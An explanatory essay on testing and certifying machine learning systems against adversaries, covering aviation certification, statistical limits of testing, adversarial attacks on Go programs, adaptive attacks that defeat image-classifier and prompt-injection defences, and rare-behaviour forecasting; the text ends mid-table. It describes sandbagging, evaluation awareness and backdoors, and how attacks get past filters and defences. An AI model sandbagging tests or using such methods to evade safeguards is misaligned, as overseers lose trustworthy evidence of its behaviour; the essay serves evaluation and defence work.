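# Testing and certifying machine learning systems when someone wants the test to fail

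## What does certifying a machine learning system mean, and who might want to defeat it?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Engineers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training program changes those numbers until the outputs fit a collection of data. The result, called a model, may recognise road signs in camera images, flag fraudulent payments or write text. Certification is an institution's decision, based on stated evidence, that a system meets a requirement and may be used. Aviation authorities certify airliner electronics, for example. There is much less agreement on how to certify a system whose behaviour comes from training, and the task is harder when someone stands to gain from the system's failure or from a misleading test.

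Most of the evidence comes from testing, formal verification and audits. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and watching for failures. Formal verification means proving that a model has a stated property for every input in a set, not just a sample. An audit is an examination of a system, or of its provider (the company or person who supplies it), by someone who answers to a party other than the provider. For a model that reads road signs, a tester might show it ten thousand photographs and count the errors. A verifier might take one photograph of a stop sign and prove that the model will recognize a stop sign in every image that differs from it by no more than a stated amount. An auditor may do both, and may also ask where the photographs came from and whether the model being tested is the one that goes into cars. The institution then has to judge whether this evidence is enough,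 which measurements alone can't settle.

An aircraft maker uses "certificate" to mean a document that records an authority's approval, while a machine learning researcher usually means a mathematical result, such as a robustness certificate, which guarantees that a model's output stays the same for every input in a stated region. *PROSAC* (2024) extends the term to a statistical procedure to "certify" that a model is robust against one specific attack, partly because it considers the usual split of data into training, validation and test sets "a poor certification instrument". Neither kind of result involves an institution's approval, and it is unclear how much an institution would gain from them. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) doubts that guarantees about defences, even when they can be computed, would clearly benefit a certification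 protocol.

### How aviation certifies ordinary software

European rules require, roughly, that an aircraft's electronic systems safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency accepts compliance with industry standards as a way of meeting these rules. For software, the standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, describes the certification process and where machine learning does not fit it.

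Engineers start with the whole aircraft. They divide its functions among systems, divide the systems into items of software and hardware, and write requirements for each item. Developers then write code to meet the requirements and keep a record that links the two in both directions. The record shows that every requirement has code behind it and that every line of code has a stated reason, which makes it easier to spot a line that might do something nobody asked for. Testers then check the running software against the same requirements. Like all tests, theirs only sample the software's behaviour, but by then people have already read and justified every line of the code.

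A learned model breaks this chain. For example, a programmer writing a routine to compute the sine of an angle might include a line that shifts large angles into a standard range and a loop that adds up the terms of a known series, and can explain what each is for. A network trained on pairs of angles and sines may give nearly the same answers, but it contains only parameters, with no line for the range or loop for the series.

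The first difficulty in certifying a machine learning system is writing complete requirements. Vidot and colleagues use the example of a function that detects runways. No text or drawing can define every way a runway may look through every sensor in every kind of weather, so developers use millions of images instead and count on the data to supply what the requirements leave out. They must then describe the conditions in which the function will operate and show statistically that the images represent those conditions, whereas the older process used a list of requirements.

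Traceability fails next, because a trained model is a very long arithmetic expression and no engineer can link one of its parameters to a requirement. Without that link, engineers also can't show that the implementation is complete. Training can introduce unintended behaviour, for instance through mislabelled data, and the usual activities neither measure nor prevent it. These problems arise even though the survey covers only a fairly easy case, in which models learn from labelled data and stop learning before they are installed.

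Vidot and colleagues expected the regulation to stay unchanged and thought the gap was in the standards. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill it. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* is the committee's analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. EUROCAE released a draft of the new standard, ED-324, for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month SAE and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, while the working group's page at EUROCAE lists a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

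### Who might want the system or the test to fail

An adversary's choices depend on where the software is weak, unlike the conditions in the aviation rule, such as fog or a biased sensor. A certifying institution may face an outside attacker, a provider who wants its system to pass, or a system whose own behaviour invalidates the test.

The outside attacker wants the system to make a mistake once it is in use. A spammer, for example, rewords an advertisement until the filter lets it through. This attacker can change the inputs and sometimes the training data, for instance by reporting legitimate mail as spam in bulk. But an altered input must keep the same correct answer. If someone replaces a stop sign with a yield sign, a model that reads "yield" is right. Similarly, a disguised malicious program must still run and do its damage.

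The provider wants the system approved and may also honestly believe in it, which makes this adversary harder to recognise. Providers control much of what an examiner sees, including the training data, the records and the copy of the system being tested. Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants and has to show that the software treats men and women alike. The firm could find out the test cases and train the software on them, or submit a less biased version than the one its customers use. Some ways of gaming a test break no rules. A driving instructor can legally take pupils round the examiner's usual route, but a pass is then weaker evidence of how they will drive elsewhere.

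The word "adversary" needs some care when applied to the system under test, because the system may not have anything like an intention to mislead. But it can change its own behaviour, which is what the test measures, and if it acts one way in the test and another way in use, the result is misleading with or without an intention. Drivers do something similar when they brake for a speed camera and accelerate after it. Researchers who evaluate language models use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, whether or not this changes what it does. They use "sandbagging" for performing below one's real capability on an evaluation.

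These adversaries can overlap. An attacker or a dishonest provider who tampers with training can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The system may then pass every test that lacks the trigger.

### Threat models and access

Calling a system secure means little until someone states whom it is secure against. Security engineers do this with a threat model, which describes what the adversary wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. For the road-sign reader, the attacker might want stop signs to be read as yield signs (a less demanding goal would be any wrong answer). They might have never seen the model's parameters, be able to put stickers on signs but not touch the camera's data, and have a few weeks and an ordinary computer. If any of these details changes, so does the evidence an examiner needs. An attacker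 who can alter the camera stream directly has much more freedom than one with stickers, which have to work at different distances and angles and in poor light.

An adversary's knowledge of a model usually depends on their access to it. With black-box access, an attacker can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the model's parameters. White-box access also lets the attacker inspect the parameters and internal computations, which makes attacks far easier because the attacker can calculate which small change to an input will raise the model's error most. Keeping the parameters secret gives only limited protection, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. An attacker with black-box access can therefore collect the model's answers, train a substitute on them and look for weaknesses in the substitute.

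The same two terms describe examiners. If an auditor with black-box access approves a model and the model's parameters later leak, the audit will have tested the model against a weaker opponent than it now faces.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* argues that certifiers need to consider adversarial attacks only where an adversary is present, since they need not assume that such inputs arise naturally. It accepts that attacks on safety-critical systems can be catastrophic where there is an adversary. The position is sensible, but it depends heavily on the threat model being right about whether an adversary exists. An institution that wrongly rules one out will exempt the system from a whole class of tests.

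### From adversarial examples to the 2017 argument

Much of the present concern goes back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Such an input is an adversarial example. If f(x) is the model's answer to an ordinary input x that it classifies correctly, then x′ is an adversarial example when

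‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where ‖x − x′‖ measures the distance between the two inputs and δ is small enough that a person sees no difference. The search for these inputs took heavy computation at first. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published a far cheaper method, the fast gradient sign method, which makes a small shift across the whole image in the direction that raises the model's error. Researchers could now produce adversarial examples in bulk, both to test models and to train more resistant ones.

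No amount of testing of this kind can settle whether a model is safe from attack, as Goodfellow and Papernot explained in June 2017 in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. A test that finds n failing inputs shows that at least n exist, but security requires showing that at most n exist. A model may withstand the fast gradient sign method and still fail against a slower, more thorough search, and an attacker need not use the tester's method.

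Statistical learning theory offers upper bounds on a model's error rate, but Goodfellow and Papernot judged them often too conservative for engineers to use. The bounds also typically cover only inputs drawn from the same source as the training data, and an attacker has no reason to use only those inputs. Goodfellow and Papernot concluded that engineers would have to verify a model's behaviour on unusual inputs as well as natural ones to make it secure, but wrote that "so far we only know how to test."

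Goodfellow and Papernot also acknowledged the limits of verification. The tools of the time tried to prove that a model's answer stays constant in a small neighbourhood around one input. Nobody can list all the inputs around which it should stay constant, and researchers had chosen neighbourhoods with simple mathematical shapes, presumably much smaller than the full range of images a person would put in the same class. Goodfellow and Papernot also left open the possibility that no model will ever be both fully accurate and fully robust, in which case no verification system could succeed.

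The essay presents CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks meant to make tests comparable, and claims that high accuracy against one of its attacks conclusively shows that a defence is strong. By the essay's own reasoning, such a result shows only that the defence withstands that implementation of that attack. An adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against the particular defence, might still succeed. The essay's argument also covers only outside attackers. A proof about one set of parameters doesn't help if the provider ships a model with different ones.

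### How much of the research deals with attackers

Whether this subject is underexplored depends on which adversary is meant. A systematic review of research from 2015 to 2020 found 217 papers on certifying machine learning for safety-critical use, including 77 on verification, 47 on robustness, 36 on uncertainty, 26 on safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), 13 on explainability and 14 on complete certification schemes. Attackers appear mainly in the robustness group, but 7 of its 47 papers explicitly address disturbances not caused by an adversary. At most 40 papers in that group therefore concern attackers, fewer than one in five of the total. This figure is rough because the review sorted papers by technique and did not count adversaries, and some of the verification papers also prove resistance to small changes of the kind an attacker might make.

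By 2020, attackers who alter inputs were well studied, though mostly in the laboratory. Most experiments used small images of handwritten digits or everyday photographs, and only about a fifth of the datasets came from driving or aviation. The reviewers noticed a lack of language data and attributed it to the scarcity of safety-critical uses for language processing. That explanation quickly became outdated. The complete certification schemes came with hardly any practical case studies. None of the six headings covers a provider who games the test or a system that behaves differently when tested.

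Even the word "adversarial" can mislead in this literature. Vidot and colleagues treat adversarial robustness as central to certification, but the abnormal inputs they list are noise, corner cases and sensor malfunctions. A model's success on all of those is little evidence of how it would perform against a person searching for its weak point.

A later review, *Auto-ART* (2026), is a preprint that promotes its own testing tool and draws on nine selected sources, so it cannot stand in for a fresh count. The tool includes more than 50 attacks, some aimed at language models and at agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions), which shows how far the range of attacks has widened. *Auto-ART* complains that defences keep arriving with confident claims of robustness that collapse under stronger attacks, rather than that research is scarce. It blames the way researchers evaluate defences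 as well as the defences themselves. "Underexplored" therefore describes the certification literature's treatment of the provider and of the system under test much better than it describes work on altered inputs, where the problem is that so many results fail to last.

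## Why is a good test record weak evidence against an attacker?

Suppose an examiner shows the road-sign reader 3,000 photographs and it names every sign correctly. The examiner can't conclude that the model never fails, but can put a limit on how often it does. Let p be the chance that the model misreads a photograph picked at random from ordinary driving. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The examiner then looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

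(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

When every test comes out clean, the statistical rule of three sets an upper limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of tests. For 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty runs of 3,000 tests would come out clean, so the examiner can claim "below 0.1%" with 95% confidence.

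The rule is common in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for people who review drug trials, recommends it for trials in which no patient had a side effect, but warns reviewers to ask how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for side effects. The same caution applies to testing a model, because a failure that no tester notices counts as a pass.

Testing can give an upper bound on the failure rate for inputs that arrive the way the test inputs did, but it doesn't show which inputs fail. If a model can receive a billion different inputs, all equally likely, a failure rate of 0.1% means that a million of them fail. The bound therefore doesn't contradict Goodfellow and Papernot, who argued that testing can't give the upper bound that security needs.

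The bound therefore depends on the inputs in use resembling those in the test. They can differ even without an attacker, for instance if the test photographs come from a dry region and the cars go to a snowy one. The examiner can fix that by testing again with photographs of snow. But an attacker picks inputs because the model gets them wrong, so testing with more photographs doesn't fix the problem.

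A model that fails on one ordinary input in a million has about a 99.7% chance (0.999999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing 3,000 random tests without a failure. A tester would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In ordinary use, if the model read a million signs a day, it would make about one mistake a day. But an attacker who has found one failing input can send it repeatedly, so the failure rate on that attacker's inputs is 100%.

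An attacker doesn't need a million attempts to find a failure that occurs by chance once in a million inputs. If the model reports its confidence, an attacker who can see only its inputs and outputs can still try small changes and keep those that lower the confidence in the right answer. Each step builds on the one before, so the length of the search depends little on how rarely the failure occurs by chance.

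Let fail(x) be 1 if the model gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise. Random testing estimates the average of fail(x) over ordinary inputs, but security depends on the worst case, which is the largest value of fail(x) over all the inputs an attacker can produce. That value is 1 if the model gets even one of those inputs wrong, however small the average is.

### Very high reliability is hard to show even without an attacker

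For some uses 0.1% is far too high. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what it would take to show that software meets such a requirement.

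They assumed that failures come at a constant but unknown rate and that the tester starts with no opinion about it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the software runs for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand clean hours give even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion clean hours require a billion clean hours of testing, or more than 114,000 years.

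A tester who already has good reason to trust the software can get by with less testing, but then almost all of the final confidence comes from that earlier trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the tester wants a 50% chance that the software will run for a million hours without failing, but is willing to test it for only a thousand. This tester has to more or less believe the software is that reliable before testing starts. The developer's history doesn't justify that much confidence. If all n products made by a method have been satisfactory, and nothing else is known about the method, the expected chance that the next one is satisfactory is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product is unsatisfactory.

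Butler and Finelli at NASA came to the same view that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Someone running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the wait falls to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten.

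Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could fix faults as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to six experimental programs and assumed the trend would hold perfectly. Even so, finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the software less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

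The testing time becomes manageable if a system receives few inputs in use and testers can run it much faster than that, and this exception may matter for machine learning. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need 1.32 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. A company can run many copies of a model in parallel, which should also shorten testing. But a person or program must also judge whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than producing the answer.

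According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These calculations apply to software that nobody is trying to break. Littlewood and Strigini said that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. An attacker in effect creates a new environment that changes in response to the system.

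### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The game of Go shows how far a system's worst-case performance can fall below its average. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, searches through possible continuations before each move. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and its attackers knew of no one who had exploited a serious weakness in it. It learned by playing against itself, so it always trained against an opponent trying to win, which might seem to be ideal preparation for an attack.

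In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could send any position to a frozen copy of KataGo's network and see the output, but couldn't see the parameters. It played against the frozen copy and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A beginner that lost every game would learn slowly, so the researchers started the adversary against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

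The first attack that Wang and colleagues found against KataGo exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Because these wins could be dismissed as a technicality, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early. The attack then lost all of 1,000 games, and they repeated the whole search for an attack.

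In the second attack, the attacking program lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on expensive consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

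The attacking program is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats easily, so an examiner who tested KataGo against stronger and stronger opponents would never have found it. Once the weakness was known, the program wasn't needed to exploit it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

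KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with the ring attack already under way. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired version, and the attacker began to win again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair after much more training, along with two other defences. In each of the nine rounds of one defence, an attacker looked for a new way to win and the defender then trained against it. The other defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. The vision transformer program reached professional strength.

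None of the defences held against a newly trained attacker. The table shows the share of games that the attacking program won. "Positions per move" is roughly how far the defending program searched, and KataGo is already superhuman at 4,096. The results up to May 2023 come from Wang and colleagues, and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

| Program under attack | Attack | Positions per move | Games the attack won |
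|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original ring attack | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring attack after further training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack after further training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack after further training | 65,536 | 56% |
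| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack after further training | 65,536 | 78% |

The most useful result here for a certifier is that the known attack won no games against the May 2023 version. Anyone who tested only with that attack would have reported complete success, yet a modified form of it later won nearly half its games against a version that searched much harder.

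The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack takes relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so they thought a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program. Their results end in 2024, and later versions may have done better.

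The Go experiments show that great average strength doesn't guarantee resistance to attack, but they can't establish how vulnerable other systems are. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues expected them to be unusually resistant, because a Go program is far better than any human and its attacker can only make legal moves. An attacker who sends text or images has many more options.

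### Methods that look for rare failures

Testers don't have to wait for rare failures to turn up. Importance sampling estimates the ordinary failure rate by testing more often where failures are likely and correcting for it afterwards. If a driving simulator produces foggy nights a hundred times as often as real roads do, each failure on a foggy night counts as one hundredth of a failure. In general, if d(x) is the probability of input x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test, then

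p = average of fail(x) · d(x)/q(x) over inputs from the test.

Importance sampling, which oversamples likely failures and reweights the results, can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. For a failure rate of one in a million, plain random testing needs about 100 million tests to bring the standard error down to 10% of the rate. In an ideal case, where half the tests fail and every failure carries the same weight, importance sampling needs only about 100. Its accuracy depends on how well the tester guesses where the failures are. If the tests almost never include some kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and the results may not show it. Even a perfect estimate gives only the failure rate in ordinary use, which an attacker can exceed by sending only inputs that cause failures.

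Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the most likely way a system could fail. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the movements of another aircraft, and chooses them step by step. It earns reward for causing a failure and loses reward for using improbable disturbances. The search produces an example of a plausible accident, not a failure rate. It may miss the most likely failure, or find none when some exist. Adaptive stress testing comes closer to an attack than random sampling does, but an attacker has no reason to avoid improbable disturbances and may do best with one that would never occur naturally.

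Another approach, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolates from the worst cases in a small test. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a request that it refuses almost every time may still get a harmful answer once in ten thousand attempts. The paper calls the probability of the unwanted answer the request's elicitation probability, which a test misses if it records only "refused".

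Jones and colleagues measure each test request's elicitation probability p, the probability that it draws a harmful answer from the model, and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). Statistical theory suggests that for many distributions, the score that only one request in n exceeds rises linearly with the logarithm of n when n is large. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. From 1,000 requests they can forecast how likely the worst of 100,000 is to draw a harmful answer, even if the model gave none during the test.

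One study tested whether a small test can predict a model's worst result on a much larger set of requests. It used several Claude models and requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, it forecast the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a request draws out the harmful information) among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

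The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the simpler method. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. In a smaller experiment that checked whether sampled answers contained a key piece of information, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted when the worst request would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

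The method also shows how small risks add up. If n requests have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

which can be close to 1 even if every single probability is low. Repeated attempts are therefore a threat in themselves, even from a person who learns nothing between them.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, because checking more would have cost too much. They expect the trend to continue smoothly to the billions of requests that real services receive. That may be right, but it is a lot to infer from ten data points, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a small test may not capture the extreme end of the distribution.

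A more serious limit is that the forecast holds only if the requests in the test and in use come from the same source. The simulated attackers in the misuse experiments wrote their requests without seeing how the model had answered earlier ones. A real attacker can take the most promising request, reword it, keep whatever works better and repeat. A few dozen rounds of this could produce a request more effective than any of the 100,000 in the forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt in this way and that the experiments did not test for it.

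They also discuss using optimisation to search for failures directly, as the Go attackers did, and warn that such a search can cover the wrong inputs or find ones too rare to occur in practice. Finding rare inputs is a drawback only when inputs arrive by chance. If the threat model includes an attacker, a failure on an input that no ordinary user would send still counts, because the attacker can send it on purpose.

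## How is a system tested against attackers who adapt to its defences?

The repaired KataGo withstood the attack it had trained on, but not a modified version of that attack. To find such a weakness before an attacker does, a tester has to design new attacks for the specific defence. Researchers learned how to do this mainly on image classifiers, by publishing defences and breaking them over several years. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is a guide that collects the lessons, and most of its advice carries over to language models.

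### The procedure

The tester starts by defining the threat model. Without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the whole picture. The threat model restricts the tester too. If a developer claims that a classifier withstands changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools it is worth knowing about but doesn't refute the claim.

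The tester assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out from the system's outputs. Fresh random noise for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed random number added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

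Next comes an attack built for this defence. For an image classifier, the tester chooses a loss function, L, which is large when the model is wrong, and changes the image in small steps that raise L:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the direction in which L rises fastest (derived from the gradient, the slope of L with respect to each pixel), α is the step size, and Proj brings the image back within the limits of the threat model. This method, projected gradient descent, repeats the single step of the fast gradient sign method many times. To adapt it to a defence, an attacker usually chooses a better L or bypasses the part of the defence that makes the gradient unreliable.

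The tester keeps raising the attack's budget until its success rate levels off. If doubling the number of steps still produces more successes, the attack needs more steps. Carlini and colleagues also recommend enlarging the permitted change to the image until the attack always works. Any classifier should fail if the attacker can change the image without limit, so an attack that never reaches 100% success is faulty.

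People also need to check which attacks succeeded, because automatic scoring makes mistakes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, verified their attacks on language models by hand. One of their attacking programs had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. Automatic graders can also miss successful attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, had a person label 618 model responses, most of which were hard to grade automatically. The person counted 494 successful attacks, while the automatic graders counted 402.

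The final report should show success against effort, and it should say what the success rate is a share of. Suppose one attack fools a model on half the test images and another fools it on the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each input before averaging:

robust accuracy = average over inputs x of the minimum over attacks a of correct(a, x)

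where correct(a, x) is 1 if the model still gives the right answer when attack a starts from x, and 0 otherwise. In the example, robust accuracy is zero.

### Gradient masking

In what researchers call gradient masking, a defence stops gradient-based attacks without removing the weakness they exploit. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few values before the image reaches the classifier. A very small change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to work out how to change the image. A slightly larger change may still fool the classifier.

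A defence can also make the gradient useless to an attacker by accident. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions. But the multiplication makes the classifier look almost perfectly certain, and the gradient of the usual loss function shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published defence in which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and a standard attack did little. When they divided the scores by a constant, the same attack showed much more accurately how weak the classifier was.

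*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can mask gradients and how an attacker can get around each. If a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, the attacker runs the defence as normal but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when calculating the gradient. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If the gradient vanishes or explodes over a long chain of computations, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to avoid that chain.

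They also listed five warning signs of masking:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails sometimes;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses;
- a larger permitted change doesn't bring more successes.

Each sign shows that the attack is performing worse than it should, but the absence of these signs is much weaker evidence that the attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues wrote that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, a study of defences that inject random noise.

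### Why published defences kept failing

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference whose developers claimed, without proof, that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The better of the other two was adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the right answers. A model trained this way still classified 47% of the attacked images correctly.

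Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed adaptive tests, and broke every one.

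Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had used. Many defenders had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without considering how the two defences differed. Others had chosen a loss function that didn't track success, so even a perfect search for its highest value could miss a working attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the sample isn't random, but they reported every defence they selected. All but one of the teams behind the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply.

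Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. At about the same time, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, an automatic test meant not to depend on the tester's skill. It runs four different attacks with fixed settings, including one that uses no gradients, which helps catch gradient masking. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, the basic version found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, and a version that needs slightly more computation did so in all but one. For 13 models, accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower than reported.

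These two positions are compatible, because Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as the minimum test for a new defence. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each of more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). AutoAttack was still a popular benchmark in 2026, when *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used it.

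Language models may eventually adapt attacks to a system's defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that broke 75% of exercise-style defences but only 13% of real ones from research. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Newer models may well do better than these results from March 2025.

### Twelve defences for language models

Two kinds of attack on language models matter most here. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the model's developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user.

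Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot the lessons from image classifiers when they began studying these attacks. Many tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks that had worked on earlier models. Others ran general-purpose attack programs with little computing power and did not adapt them to the defence.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on twelve defences. Some add instructions to the model's input, such as by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Others train the model on examples of attacks, or use a second model as a filter. The rest rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON, for instance, runs the model a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions, since those actions probably came from the untrusted text rather than from the user.

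Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences using four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. In all four, the attacker proposes an input, scores the result and uses the most promising attempts to write the next ones. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to beat it. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

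The table shows part of the results for prompt injection. The fixed attack is a standard template. The search tried up to 800 inputs in each of 80 test scenarios. Its success rate is the share of scenarios in which it found at least one working input, and "Median tries" covers only those scenarios.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median tries | GPT-5 Mini: search | Median tries |
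|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
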